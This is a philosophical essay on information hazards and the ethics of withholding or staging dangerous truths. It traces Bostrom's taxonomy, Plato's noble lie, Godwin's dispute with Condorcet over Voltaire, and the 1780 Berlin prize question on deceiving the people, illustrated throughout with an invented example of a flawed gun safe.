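# Information hazards and staged disclosure: the case for and against withholding dangerous truths until a society is ready

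## What counts as withholding a dangerous truth

Withholding a dangerous truth means keeping quiet about something you know because someone could get hurt if it spread. For example, an engineer who tests household safes might find that a popular model, sold for storing guns, opens without its code when handled in a particular way. If word got out, parents could move their guns, but a burglar or a curious twelve-year-old could open the safe. The engineer has to decide whom to tell, how much to say and when. This example is invented, but virologists, software-security researchers and AI companies face real versions of it. The English philosopher William Godwin was arguing about a political version as early as 1793, when he objected to any "artificial plan of piecemeal communication".

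This kind of danger is usually called an information hazard. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined it as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". False information also does harm, as when someone takes a carcinogenic drug believing it is safe, but Bostrom's definition excludes it.

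A hazard is a risk, so the harm may never come. According to a post for Convergence Analysis, a research group concerned with existential risk, a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can be an information hazard even if the technology turns out to be safe. But there must be some specific reason to expect trouble. The post describes applying the label to all biological research as unhelpful, and that seems right, because such a broad label wouldn't help anyone decide what to withhold.

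Calling a truth an information hazard also doesn't settle what to do about it. Bostrom doesn't weigh the harms in his catalogue against the benefits of information, and he thinks that in many cases the best response to a hazard is to do nothing, because ignorance has its own, often greater, dangers. While the engineer stays quiet, families keep trusting a box that doesn't lock. It also matters who would be harmed. Bostrom mentions a criminal whose whereabouts might reach the police, which is a hazard for the criminal but good for most other people. Similarly, a fact that a government calls dangerous may threaten the government but benefit most other people.

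### Truths that enable and truths that disrupt

An enabling truth is dangerous because someone can use it to do harm. For example, a burglar who already wants to rob you can do so once he knows where you keep your money and when you will be home. How to open a gun safe is also an enabling truth.

People call a disruptive truth dangerous because those who come to believe it will behave differently or stop supporting something they used to support. Bostrom's example is corruption. A person does best by following the official rules when few people take bribes, but loses out by following them when many do. So how honestly someone acts depends partly on how honest they think everyone else is, and true news that bribery is common can make it more common. Similarly, office workers who learn that all their colleagues pad their expenses may start doing it too. Whether such news has the predicted effect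 is a matter of evidence, and the people making the prediction often have an interest in keeping the news quiet.

Some truths hurt only the person who learns them. When work made Bostrom's father miss a football match, he would avoid the news so that he could watch the repeat without knowing the result, but Bostrom's grandfather could never quite keep it to himself. A sadder case is a dying mother whose son has died in a war, and a letter with the news that may or may not reach her in time. The Convergence Analysis post favours the name "knowledge hazards" for this group, and warns that some people wrongly use "information hazard" to mean only these cases. Withholding the letter isn't obviously kind, because the mother may want to change her will, and on some accounts of a good life it is worse to die happily deceived than to know the truth. That decision is between her and whoever holds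 the letter, but disputes are harder when what one person learns harms someone else.

One fact can do more than one kind of damage. If a flaw in a gun safe becomes widely known, burglars can exploit it, and some owners may decide that safes are useless and leave their guns in a drawer. These two effects are worth distinguishing because they need different remedies. A better latch would stop burglars from using the flaw, but it wouldn't change the owners' belief that safes are useless.

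### Silence, deception and not looking

In *Secrets vs. Lies*, the philosopher James Edwin Mahon describes keeping a secret as not sharing information with someone, without deceiving them. He places secrecy on a scale of how much information the speaker shares. Candour is at one end, and towards the other end come reticence, secrecy, deception and finally lying.

The engineer could end up at several points on that scale. If she chats with a stranger on a train and doesn't mention safes because nothing in the conversation calls for it, she is being reticent. If her neighbour asks her which gun safe to buy and she changes the subject, she is keeping a secret. If she answers that the model passed its certification test, which is true, and lets him draw the wrong conclusion, she deceives him, and if she tells him it's a good safe, she lies.

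The certification answer counts as deception although every word of it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives a similar example. John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week, and she replies that he has been ill with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she also had a date with him the night before. On the traditional definition, a lie requires a statement, so nobody can lie by omission. But a person can deceive by staying silent and, on a common view, by causing someone to go on believing a falsehood they already believed.

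Withholding a dangerous truth can amount to deception when it leaves people with a false belief. Suppose an engineer knows a trick for opening a gun safe that its owners believe is secure. If she says nothing, they will go on believing it. Whether she is deceiving them depends largely on what she intends. She may keep quiet so that burglars won't learn the trick, in which case the owners' mistake is a side effect she would gladly be rid of. But if she wants the owners to go on trusting the safe, perhaps because the maker pays her, her silence is deceptive.

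Thomas Carson, in *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, also distinguishes withholding information from deception (roughly, intentionally causing someone to have false beliefs). But according to Mahon's review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Carson's book *Lying and Deception* allows that withholding can count as deception when there is a clear expectation, a promise or a professional duty to tell. For example, Carson thinks a tax adviser deceives her client if she knows of a legitimate exemption and doesn't mention it. Mahon isn't sure, because a duty to speak doesn't prove that the adviser meant her client to believe anything false.

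Mahon looks right about the word, but the client overpays either way. A product-safety regulator that withholds a warning is in much the same position as the adviser, because people take its silence, unlike a private engineer's, to mean that there is nothing to report.

The philosopher Sissela Bok held that every lie needs a justification but that not every secret does. Mahon disagrees, arguing that keeping a secret also needs one, though a weaker one will do. Mahon's rule works better for dangerous truths. A person can reasonably keep her salary to herself without explaining why, but someone who knows that a gun safe doesn't lock needs a reason to stay silent, because other people's children could be hurt.

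Declining to research a hazard is different from withholding what is known about it. Bostrom notes that someone worried about a hazard can put less effort into discovering it, without suppressing anything. He suggests that the United States might hold back from developing electromagnetic-pulse weapons because it relies so heavily on electronics that such weapons would help its adversaries more. An engineer who never tests the safe withholds nothing, but she also can't warn anyone about the flaw, which a thief could still find.

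### Plato's noble lie

Plato's noble lie is a plan for managing what citizens believe, usually read as a plan to deceive them. In the third book of the *Republic*, in Paul Shorey's translation for *Plato in Twelve Volumes* (1930), Socrates asks how the founders of an ideal city might get everyone, "if possible the rulers themselves", to believe a useful falsehood. The citizens are to think that they dreamed their upbringing, and that they and their weapons were really being formed under the earth until the earth, their mother, gave birth to them. They must therefore defend the land and treat one another as brothers. According to the story, the god who made them mixed gold into those fit to rule, silver into their helpers, and iron and brass into the farmers and craftsmen. Children usually take after their parents, but not always, so the rulers must demote a son with iron in him to the workshops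 and promote one with gold.

Socrates asks whether there is any way to get people to believe this. His companion Glaucon answers that the first generation won't, but their sons and everyone who comes after might, and Socrates is content with that.

An engineer who waits six months to disclose something is withholding a truth that she intends to tell. The founders in Plato's *Republic* tell a falsehood, and Socrates sets no date for explaining it. They expect later generations to believe it more firmly than the first did, so the passage of time entrenches the falsehood instead of bringing disclosure closer.

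In *Why the Philosopher Kings will believe the Noble Lie*, Catherine Rowett reads the passage more charitably. The Greek word *pseudos* means something false, but not necessarily a lie, and she takes the myth as a metaphor. The "birth" is the moment when young adults finish their schooling, and rulers who have studied philosophy realize that they really had been living in a sort of dream. If she is right, nobody is trying to fool the rulers. But the founders still made the story up, and Rowett accepts that ordinary citizens will never learn enough philosophy to see its meaning for themselves. On either reading, the myth is a poor model for someone deciding when to publish an awkward fact.

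### Time, audience and detail

Full disclosure would mean the engineer publishes everything she knows, to everyone, today. Staged disclosure means she releases it in steps, and she can vary how much she releases, to whom, and when.

One way to withhold a dangerous truth is to delay it. Everyone gets the whole report, but only after six months, when the maker has had a chance to design a better latch. Meanwhile, families who trust the old latch are at risk without knowing it.

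She can also choose her audience, telling the maker everything on the first day, the safety regulator a week later, then the registered owners, and finally the public. Mahon cites the legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele's point that a person can keep a secret from some people and not from others, and that a government agency can keep one from an entire population. But each new group makes a leak more likely, and the list always misses somebody, such as a person who bought the safe second-hand.

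Or she can hold back detail. On the first day she tells everyone that this model isn't fit for storing guns, but not how to open it. For the safe this looks like the best option, because parents need only the model number, and burglars can't use the flaw without knowing the trick.

Bostrom separates specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, from general ideas, and notes that a well-prepared person may need only the idea. Sometimes it helps just to know that something is possible. A thief who reads that a model of safe can be opened without its code can buy one and try to work out how. Withholding the details therefore protects people only as long as the details are hard to work out.

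In practice, the engineer would probably combine all three by sending the maker a full report now, warning owners the same day without describing the method, and publishing it once the new latches are installed.

Withholding detail helps much less when the truth is disruptive. If the fear is that people will cheat once they believe cheating is common, even a summary would be harmful, because the summary is that cheating is common. The remaining options are to delay telling everyone or to tell only some people. Either way, somebody has to decide when everyone else is fit to hear it.

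### What ends the delay

A delay can end on a set date or when a readiness condition is met, meaning a state of affairs that has to hold before the truth comes out. "Nine in ten registered owners have fitted the new latch" is a readiness condition that someone outside the company could check. "The public is calm enough to hear this" is also one, but it's hard to say what would count as meeting it, and people who prefer silence can always answer "not yet". A set date has the opposite fault, because the truth comes out then even if owners haven't fitted the new latch.

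The latch is a countermeasure, something that removes or reduces the harm from a published hazard. Delay is most useful when somebody is using the time to build one. Disruptive truths can have countermeasures too, though these tend to be laws. Bostrom imagines genetic tests that tell people a great deal about their future health, while privacy legislation keeps the results from insurers. People at high risk buy more insurance, premiums rise, people at low risk drop out, and in the extreme case the market collapses. He admits that the extreme case is unrealistic, since much of the variation in people's health isn't genetic. Publicly funded health care for everyone would avoid the problem without hiding anybody's test result.

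Rediscovery, in which someone else finds the withheld truth independently, weakens the case for delay. The engineer controls only her own report. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a one-in-twenty chance each month that another person finds the trick. The chance that somebody has found it is then about 26% after six months and about 71% after two years, and that person may not tell the maker. For any steady risk of this kind, even if silence adds a lot of safety in the first months, it adds less and less later, while the harm to the owners continues.

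Even if the trick is dangerous, the engineer still has to work out whether a delay would do more good than harm. That depends on whether a countermeasure is coming, whether it will arrive before a thief does, and what happens to the owners in the meantime. She also has to ask whether she is the right person to judge. Bostrom cites Arthur Kantrowitz, who warned in writing about national security that insiders get status and power from their access to secrets, so it is no surprise when they see publication as a danger. An engineer who works for the maker would have a similar reason to conclude that the world wasn't ready.

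## Godwin's case against releasing truth in stages

In *An Enquiry Concerning Political Justice* (1793), Godwin argued that anyone who knows something important about morals, religion or government should tell people all of it, even if it shocks them, rather than wait for the world to be ready. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin (1756–1836)*, he began the book to explore how government can best benefit humanity, and he and his publisher wanted to draw on the interest created by the French Revolution. But many people at the time feared that talk of equality would end in massacre, so Godwin had to explain why a reformer should still speak openly.

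The truths Godwin had in mind were mostly political. He thought that monarchy and inherited rank were unjust and that property should be far more equal, and he took the truth of these views for granted. Someone who thinks they are mistaken won't want them spread quickly. Godwin would have invited that person to argue against them, since he expected a true claim to survive scrutiny.

### Condorcet's defence of Voltaire

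The view Godwin argued against came from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher who wrote a life of Voltaire. Voltaire attacked superstition and war throughout his career but was gentle with kings, and Condorcet wanted to defend him for it. In Godwin's English version, Condorcet says that people become freer as they become better informed, but that reformers should hide this from despots, who would otherwise unite against the progress of reason. So Voltaire told kings that superstition was their enemy, warned them about ambitious priests, and argued that the assassinations and religious wars would return without freedom of thought.

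Voltaire could have said, just as truly, that superstition and ignorance support despotism. But according to Condorcet, the public wasn't ready for that truth, and saying it would soon have ended Voltaire's career. Truth taught "by moderate degrees" prepares people for equality. If writers teach it without restraint, either someone suppresses it early or it causes upheavals that fail because they come too soon.

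Godwin prints the French in a note, and his translation is loose. In the French, Condorcet seems more worried that the reformers might lose a fight than that the public is immature. He wants to wait until reason has gathered enough strength. He warns that a people can lose its liberty if reformers attack its oppressors before enlightening the citizens, since a single battle has often led to centuries of servitude. He also claims that if Voltaire had acted differently, neither Montesquieu nor Rousseau could have written their works.

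Condorcet's argument combines two fears about revealing the link between knowledge and liberty. The link is an enabling truth for a despot, who can use it to decide what to suppress, and a disruptive truth for the public, because people who believe it may revolt before they can win. Voltaire couldn't explain the link to citizens in a printed book without also explaining it to kings.

On Condorcet's account, Voltaire did more than keep quiet about the threat that free thought posed to kings' power. He told them something true so that they would overlook that threat. This was deception, like the engineer's answer that the safe had passed its certification test.

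Godwin accuses Condorcet of "cowardly distrust" in the power of truth. He points out that caution didn't protect Voltaire, whom courts and ministers persecuted for sixty years and who ended up living on a border, with a home on each side. Godwin concludes that Voltaire would have been no less safe if he had been bolder. That doesn't follow, because a government that harasses a man for mild attacks might kill him for stronger ones. Condorcet's claim about Montesquieu and Rousseau is just as hard to check.

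Both men want people's minds to improve gradually. Godwin thinks writers will achieve this better by "exhibiting as much truth as possible, enlightening a few" and letting knowledge spread at its own pace than by planning its release. He says books are hard to destroy, so the truth's opponents are no threat to it. He regards someone as an impostor if they get him to accept a little truth in order to surprise him into accepting a lot of it.

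### Does truth need a timetable?

Godwin thought a planned release was unnecessary because truth spreads by degrees anyway. People make discoveries in a certain order, and each one prepares them for the next. In the last book of *Political Justice*, he added that people are most likely to lose their self-control when they meet a truth suddenly and without preparation. Condorcet could have agreed, but he thought outspoken writers caused these shocks, while Godwin blamed writers who had withheld the truth.

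Godwin's picture fits his own book quite well. A long argument against monarchy can only persuade people who read and follow it, so it reaches a few patient readers first and everyone else later. But some truths can be stated in one sentence and understood without any study. If a clerk finds out that a judge has been taking bribes, the whole town can know by evening.

Godwin also points to the steady advance of knowledge since the invention of printing, which is good evidence that knowledge can grow without anyone directing it. But he complains in the same chapter that almost everyone tells only as much of the truth as they think their contemporaries can bear. If he is right, knowledge advanced while writers were holding a great deal back, so its advance doesn't show that holding back does harm.

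Godwin also argues that part of a truth can be more dangerous than the whole, because it leaves room for error. Voltaire's tactic illustrates this, although Godwin doesn't use it as an example. A reader who learned only that superstition was the enemy of kings might conclude that kings were the natural friends of freedom, which is nearly the opposite of what Condorcet believed.

But only some partial truths mislead people. If an engineer tells a safe's owner only that "this safe isn't fit for storing guns," the owner learns part of what the engineer knows but won't come to believe anything false. Everyone who speaks leaves something out, as Godwin accepted in *Illustrations of Sincerity*, an appendix to the third edition of *Political Justice* (1798). He wrote there that we can only come close to communicating a truth in its pure form.

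### What secrecy does to the person who keeps a secret

Godwin says we begin by deceiving ourselves so that we can deceive others with a clear conscience. To show how secrecy damages a person's judgement, he gives the example of a reformer in Portugal, where the Inquisition would punish him for his opinions. If the reformer tells nobody what he thinks, he never hears the objections that would make him correct his views or find better arguments for them. Godwin expects the reformer also to stop thinking boldly, because he knows he will never share the results.

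This seems to me one of Godwin's better arguments.

Someone who keeps a discovery secret because it seems dangerous can't easily find out that it is harmless or false. The engineer, for instance, may have tested a damaged safe. But a few competent critics at the manufacturer could tell her so. The argument therefore counts against telling nobody, but much less against telling some people before others.

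Godwin replies that a reformer who confides in a few friends will probably misjudge one of them over the years, and the inquisitor will hear a rumour. The reformer then has to deny it, and if his questioner names the friend who reported it, he may have to call an honest man a liar. Keeping a secret within a group can therefore turn withholding into deception. The engineer can avoid this by answering questions with "I can't discuss that yet", but an inquisitor would treat that answer from the reformer as a confession.

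### When people discover the concealment

Godwin warns that concealment "lays a mine, and prepares an explosion". While reformers keep their real opinions to themselves, rulers hear only mild complaints, so they feel secure and refuse to compromise. Ordinary people hear nothing, and when they eventually find out what others hid from them, they are furious and face an obstinate government.

Condorcet and Godwin both believe that cautious writers lull rulers into feeling safe. Condorcet approves of this because he thinks alarmed despots would crush the reformers. Godwin would rather alarm rulers early, because he thinks they would see that they can't win and would make concessions. He argues that the rich care more about justice than satirists suppose, and that their servants and supporters would desert them once their cause seemed lost.

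Much depends on how frightened rulers respond. Some might give way, but a despot with a loyal army might not. Godwin expected the Portuguese authorities to silence a reformer who spoke out, and that was the kind of government that worried Condorcet.

The public's anger depends on what people discover. If the owners of a gun safe learn after a shooting that the engineer had known about the flaw for two years, they will have good reason to be furious and may not believe her next warning. But if she told them on the first day that the model was unsafe and that she would publish the method in six months, they have much less to discover. The danger Godwin describes therefore comes mainly from secret delays. He presents it as a general tendency and gives no actual case, so we can't judge from his argument how large the danger is.

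### Suppression and violence

Godwin also doubts that anyone can suppress truth for long. He says people keep enquiring, so a ruler can stop them only through constant repression. That requires "the most unmitigated despotism" and makes people timid and servile. He compares this policy to keeping slaves ignorant so that they stay obedient.

This is a powerful objection to censorship, but the engineer doesn't need a police force to keep quiet about her own discovery. She would need one only to stop everyone else from testing safes. Godwin's argument therefore has little force against a six-month delay. It works best against secrets that have to last for generations, because other people will keep rediscovering them unless somebody stops them from looking.

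Godwin then considers the worst case, in which telling the truth leads to a massacre. He describes killers hunting people from house to house and tearing them from the arms of their families. But he still thinks reformers should speak, because the horror would last a moment and ages of happiness would follow. He blames the killings on the errors that despotism had taught people. He compares a society that refuses the truth to a man with a dislocated limb who refuses to have it put back because it will hurt.

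The comparison leaves out that the people who die in a massacre get none of the happiness that follows, whereas a patient accepts pain in his own arm for his own recovery. A doctor also knows from experience that a limb will heal, but nobody had seen the ages of happiness that Godwin predicted. Even if despotism is to blame for the killers' errors, a writer who can foresee the killings still has to decide whether to publish now.

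Godwin didn't think such a massacre was likely. He told reformers to avoid inflammatory language and violence, and to wait calmly for people to be convinced. He accepted limits on how reformers spoke and acted, as long as they didn't hide what they believed.

### Knowing how to do harm

All these arguments rest on Godwin's belief in what he calls the "omnipotence of truth". He thinks that people act on what they judge to be best, and that vicious conduct "is always the result of narrow views". He therefore expects truth to make people better by changing what they want, so that someone who is clearly shown that what he is doing is wrong will stop choosing to do it.

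Even if Godwin is right that moral truths make people good, it doesn't follow that every truth is safe to publish. Learning how to open a gun safe, for example, doesn't change what a burglar wants, but it lets him get the guns.

Godwin mentions Digby, one of the conspirators in the Gunpowder Plot of 1605 to blow up the English Parliament, as someone who meant well but knew too little. Digby's case shows how moral and technical knowledge differ, since a better understanding of justice might have stopped him, while knowing more about gunpowder would only have helped him.

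Godwin could answer that nobody will want to rob a house or blow up a parliament once moral truths have spread far enough. Even if that is true, dangerous methods may well spread first. By his own account, moral arguments persuade people slowly, whereas a burglar can use a method on the day he reads it. Godwin's point about printing is also a reason for caution, because if nobody can destroy a book in circulation, a writer who publishes a dangerous method by mistake can't take it back.

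The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin* helps explain Godwin's confidence. According to the entry, his idea of what benefits people is inseparable from the development of truth and wisdom, so his position looks more like perfectionism (roughly, the view that a good life consists in developing our best capacities) than utilitarianism. If growing wiser is most of what benefits people, it is hard to see how learning a truth could harm them.

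By 1798 Godwin had come close to defining political truth as harmless. He described it as the science of weighing which measures would bring welfare to a community, and said that it was a contradiction to suppose that knowing it could injure people. But his argument doesn't cover how to get into a gun safe or the genetic sequence of a virus, because neither is a political truth in this sense.

He also became less sure that reason governs conduct. According to Thomas's *William Godwin*, he acknowledged in the second edition that moral questions are much harder to answer correctly than he had suggested, and that reasoning can't move people to act unless they care about the outcome. This is a large concession, because it means a burglar who doesn't care about his victims could understand an excellent argument against burglary and still steal.

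### What "enlightening a few" concedes

Godwin concedes something to Condorcet when he talks about "enlightening a few". He accepts that most people won't understand a new truth at first and will learn it later from those who do. A gradualist could call this staged disclosure by audience, in which the book's difficulty creates the delay that Condorcet wanted writers to create deliberately.

Godwin concedes even more in his advice to the reformer in Portugal. He imagines the reformer arguing that if he spoke out he would die and soon be forgotten, but that he might change the whole country by revealing his opinions gradually. Godwin tells him to leave. Other people should publish these truths in England and France, and their example may "after some time" prepare the Portuguese to receive them well. So Portugal gets the truth later than England, once it is readier to hear it. This is very close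 to the result Condorcet wanted, though Godwin's advice isn't much help to a reformer who can't leave.

Godwin also denies that sincerity requires people to stop strangers in the street to tell them their opinions, or to constantly discuss the deepest truths with the uneducated. He requires people to hide nothing when asked, and to say at the start of an argument what they mean to prove. They can then ask their listeners to be patient while they go through their reasons one at a time.

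Godwin has no objection to teaching things in order, as long as the teacher doesn't hide where the lessons lead. A teacher who starts with arithmetic and tells the class that algebra comes next isn't deceiving anyone. Voltaire, as Condorcet describes him, hid where he was leading his readers because some of them would have tried to stop him if they had known.

An engineer who announces a flaw but withholds how to exploit it until a stated date fails Godwin's demand for a frank answer to every question. But nobody could call her an impostor, because she has told everyone what she is withholding and when she will publish it.

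### From the fugitive of 1745 to the hunted man

In 1793, Godwin refused to make an exception to truthfulness even to save a life. He imagines a man who fought in 1745 for the Pretender, the Stuart claimant to the British throne, and fled when his side lost. The fugitive meets a party of loyalists who are looking for him but don't know his face. When they ask him for information, he saves his life by encouraging their belief that he is someone else. Godwin thinks the fugitive should have told them the truth, even though he would have died.

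Godwin argues that if a fugitive may lie to escape an unjust punishment, a forger who could still become a useful member of society may also lie to escape punishment. Anyone who had committed one crime would then have a right to commit another to get away with it. Godwin also compares moral rules to the law of gravity, which lets us predict the results of what we do. He thinks keeping a general rule does more good than any single breach of it could.

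The fugitive's identity is an enabling truth for the loyalists, and this was the kind of case on which Godwin later changed his mind.

In *Of Sincerity* (1798), in the third edition, Godwin separates three degrees of honesty. The least demanding is to say only what you can somehow explain as true. A person could meet this standard with the certification answer about the gun safe. The second degree also rules out saying anything you expect your listener to misunderstand. Someone who follows it doesn't actively mislead anyone but often withholds information. The highest degree is perfect frankness, which rules out every kind of concealment.

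Godwin thinks we should be perfectly frank. He says that avoiding active deception might be enough if our main duty were to do our neighbours no harm, but that we must also promote their welfare, which often requires telling them things. He adds that people who regularly pretend not to know what they know have to become experts at evasion, and that their neighbours come to distrust them. That seems right about people who feign ignorance, but it is less convincing about those who openly say there is something they can't discuss.

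In *Illustrations of Sincerity*, Godwin then asks how a person should behave while most other people aren't sincere. In 1793 he had said that a duty doesn't lapse because our neighbours neglect it, but now he says that what we should do often depends on what others will do. It would be pointless, for example, to pay your share of a bridge when you know that nobody else will pay theirs. He also accepts that someone can lose his usefulness or his life because of an "ill-timed truth".

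The fugitive returns in this appendix as a virtuous man whom usurpers are hunting and will kill if they find him. Godwin asks whether he may lie about who he is, and whether a friend who knows his secret may lie for him. In favor of honesty, Godwin says that lying weakens the liar and spreads distrust, and that a brave and reasonable answer might win over the pursuers. Against it, he says that people who hate the man won't admire his courage, that perhaps nobody else will hear of it, and that society would lose everything he might have done with the rest of his life. He adds that even the most virtuous man is probably insincere in some small way every day, so it would be odd for him to die rather than break the same rule to save his life.

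Godwin now defends the lie. He holds that the duty of sincerity lapses when disclosure would cause a "great and manifest evil" that appears to outweigh the damage insincerity would do to people's trust in one another. He adds that if this justifies lying to save oneself, lying to save a neighbour is at least as justified.

How much a lie damages trust depends on the setting. Godwin thinks a man probably needn't be scrupulous if a drunken bigot points a pistol at him in private and demands that he accept a creed. But if a court offers to cancel his sentence if he publicly renounces a belief he is proud of, Godwin thinks he should probably refuse. The whole nation is watching the court, so a lie there would damage trust more.

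This rule would let the engineer withhold the method, because the harm from publishing it is great and easy to foresee, and because owners who know what she is withholding and why would have little reason to trust her less. She would still have to warn them about the flaw.

It is harder to say whether Voltaire would qualify for the exception. A league of despots against reason would have been a great evil, but not a manifest one, because Condorcet was guessing at how kings would react. But Godwin says in the same appendix that all human affairs are uncertain and that we have to act on the greater probability, so a gradualist with a good enough forecast could claim the exception. Godwin realized that his rule made everyone a judge in his own case, and answered that this is unavoidable in morals.

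### Admitting that you are withholding something

Godwin attaches a condition to his exception. He says some moralists didn't want to admit that insincerity could ever be right, so they claimed the only thing to fear was telling a truth in a way that had the effects of a falsehood. On that view, someone who keeps quiet because others would misunderstand him is still serving the truth.

In *Illustrations of Sincerity*, Godwin replies that a person either tells the truth or suppresses it. If suppressing it is ever a duty, he says, "let it be known to be such", because the person will then at least remember that only an emergency can justify it. He also thinks the moralists' test is too convenient, because people can misunderstand any truth, so a lazy or timid person could use the test to avoid ever saying anything. A hospital uses the same excuse when it withholds its death rates because the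 figures would "only confuse patients".

Godwin is just as strict about honesty when stating the rule itself, so he wants people to know that it has an exception. It would be easier to tell everyone that it has none so that nobody abuses it, but he points out that this would mean deceiving people while telling them never to deceive. His position is close to the publicity condition, which requires that a moral principle could be stated openly to the people it governs.

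People can know the general rule without learning the particular secret, so the hunted man doesn't have to tell his pursuers that he is lying. A safety agency, for instance, could announce that it sometimes delays publishing technical details, and explain when and for how long. Voltaire could not have announced his plan this way, because even the general policy would have warned the kings.

### What else Godwin changed

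Godwin also toned down his predictions. In 1793 he wrote that if everyone told all the truth they knew, hardly any major falsehood would remain in the civilized world after three years. In *Of Sincerity* he says only that no one can predict how short the reign of "usurpation and folly" would be. In the last book of the first edition, he calls the unfettered progress of truth "always salutary", but in the third edition he calls the progress of investigation "perhaps always salutary".

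Godwin retreated furthest on violence. In 1798 he no longer asks his readers to accept a massacre for the sake of liberty. He attributes the claim that liberty is worth a bloody revolution to unnamed "friends of reform", and he sees considerable force in the objection that nobody should expose mankind to the greatest calamities on the basis of a prediction. He still thinks reformers should publish, because he is defending discussion, not revolution, and he expects discussion to correct political evils with little or no disorder.

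Godwin even sees a possible benefit in delay. With Europe's political parties so angry, he writes, any extra time before an explosion is perhaps an advantage, as long as people don't spend it in "torpor and indifference". A gradualist could say much the same, though Godwin isn't recommending that anyone withhold a truth.

Condorcet's defence of Voltaire doesn't appear in the 1798 chapter on sincerity or in the appendix about the hunted man. But in the last book Godwin still attacks the maxim of telling people only as much as they can bear, although he now calls it "suspicious" rather than "pernicious". In his preface to the third edition of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Political Justice*, dated July 1797, he described the changes as numerous but not fundamental. That description fits his general preference for frankness. It is harder to accept for the case of the hunted man, because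 Godwin allowed him to lie in 1798 after holding in 1793 that he had a duty to die.

Godwin returned to the subject late in life, in an essay on frankness and reserve in *Thoughts on Man* (1831). In *William Godwin and Political Justice*, Weston quotes a manuscript note from about the same year in which Godwin wonders whether he could "take away all paradox" from his most famous book and leave only the truth.

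When Godwin died in 1836, he left unpublished essays on Christianity. In 1793 he had named religion as one of the subjects on which sincerity obliged him to tell what he knew. He may have withheld the essays as a late concession to Condorcet, or they may have gone unpublished for another reason, such as illness or the lack of a willing publisher. Unless we know the reason, we can't tell whether he had changed his mind.

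## The claim that a society is not ready

In 1777 the Royal Prussian Academy of Sciences in Berlin announced an essay contest for 1780 on whether it is useful to the people to be deceived, "either by being induced into new errors, or by being maintained in existing ones". According to Kant in the Classroom's *Academy of Sciences Essay Contests*, the Academy's questions generally drew about a dozen entries, but this one drew 42.

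People who want to withhold a truth often say the public isn't ready for it. The people behind the Berlin contest disagreed about whether the public would ever be ready, and why.

### The Berlin prize question

The question grew out of an argument between Frederick the Great, king of Prussia, and the French mathematician Jean Le Rond d'Alembert. *Do the People Benefit from Being Deceived?* (Décultot, 2023) traces the argument through their letters. In 1769 Frederick asked whether a people could do without fables in its religion. He thought it could not, because a few wise professors reach hardly anyone, while everyone else absorbs superstition from infancy.

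The next April, Frederick put his view more carefully. He wrote that it would be wrong to deceive people on the first day of the world, because there would be no errors yet. But errors exist now, and he thought anyone who has to lead a large crowd towards one goal will sometimes need illusions. He wouldn't condemn the Roman general Scipio for winning his troops' confidence by pretending to have dealings with a nymph. He also expected even a colony of unbelievers to develop superstitions within some years.

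D'Alembert thought superstition prevails because children are taught it first. He believed that ignorant people would prefer common sense to absurdities if they met both at the same time, and that even when reason came late, perseverance was enough for it to prevail. So he disliked a remark attributed to the writer Fontenelle, that even with a fistful of truths he would keep his fingers closed. D'Alembert replied that philosophers should open one finger at a time, because those who open their hands too suddenly get their fists cut off and those who keep them shut fail mankind.

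On Frederick's view the public would never be ready, but on d'Alembert's, people were unready mostly because of what others had taught them, and better teaching could change that. An anonymous *Essay on Prejudices* (1770), usually attributed to Baron d'Holbach, went further and accused rulers of keeping people ignorant and then taking advantage of their credulity. Frederick published a rebuttal, asking what anyone would gain by correcting a man whose illusions make him happy. That objection would apply equally at any later date, so it doesn't support waiting until people are ready.

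In 1777 d'Alembert suggested that the Academy ask about deceiving the people, partly because its latest question, on the "primitive force" behind natural effects, was attracting ridicule. King Frederick imposed the new subject, and the academicians settled the wording with him. He also ordered them to exclude any essay that attacked a government. This made it awkward for entrants to give him the most obvious reply, that actual rulers lie for their own benefit.

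Thirty essays remained after the Academy set aside those that were late, signed, duplicated or withdrawn. On 25 May 1780, a week before the award, the judges decided to split the prize, a gold medal worth 50 ducats, between Rudolf Zacharias Becker, who answered no, and Frédéric de Castillon, who answered yes. The Comte de Mirabeau, a French writer, later complained that the Academy had decided like a congregation of Capuchin friars rather than an assembly of philosophers.

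Becker defined the people as all "inhabitants who do not study". That included much of the nobility, so by his definition anyone who says the people aren't ready is also saying that many of those who govern them aren't. He argued that human beings of every class have a natural drive to improve their situation, and that laws are useful only if they help people to perfect themselves. False beliefs hinder that improvement. A farmer who thinks a curse is killing his cattle, for instance, won't clean the water trough. According to Décultot, Becker held that only a bad government has an interest in illusions, because it fears people's anger at what it takes from them.

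Becker therefore wanted unlimited freedom of the press, partly because he thought that under a good government the nation is educated enough to despise writings contrary to good sense and virtue. This reason also depends on the society being ready, and it leaves open what should happen in a nation that isn't yet so well educated.

Castillon, whose position was close to the king's, wanted to protect religion. He doubted that reason was universal or that it did much for human happiness. If he was right, some people might be better off with an error than with a truth they couldn't use. But a general doubt about reason can't establish that this holds for any particular people or any particular truth.

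### Condorcet's answer

Condorcet also answered the question. *Frederick the Great and Jean Le Rond d'Alembert on Philosophy* (Lim, 2017) describes his response as a vehement no, which he published only in 1790. That answer seems hard to reconcile with his praise of Voltaire for hiding from kings that free thought threatened them.

The two positions are more compatible than they seem. The Academy asked whether deceiving people is useful to them. Voltaire misled kings for the benefit of their subjects, and Condorcet could approve of that without believing that it helped the kings. He also praised Voltaire for waiting to disclose a truth, which doesn't require telling the public anything false.

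But the public read the same half-truth as the kings, and it could mislead them too. If error never benefits the people, Condorcet has to count this against Voltaire's method, which brings him closer to Godwin's reply to him three years later.

### Putting up with a prejudice

The Berlin philosopher Moses Mendelssohn took a position between Becker's and Castillon's in *On the Question: What Does It Mean to Enlighten?* (1784). He thought a truth could be good for someone as a human being but bad for him as a citizen. When a useful truth can't spread without destroying the religious and moral principles people live by, he said, an enlightener who cares about virtue will proceed cautiously and tolerate a prejudice rather than drive out the truth bound up with it.

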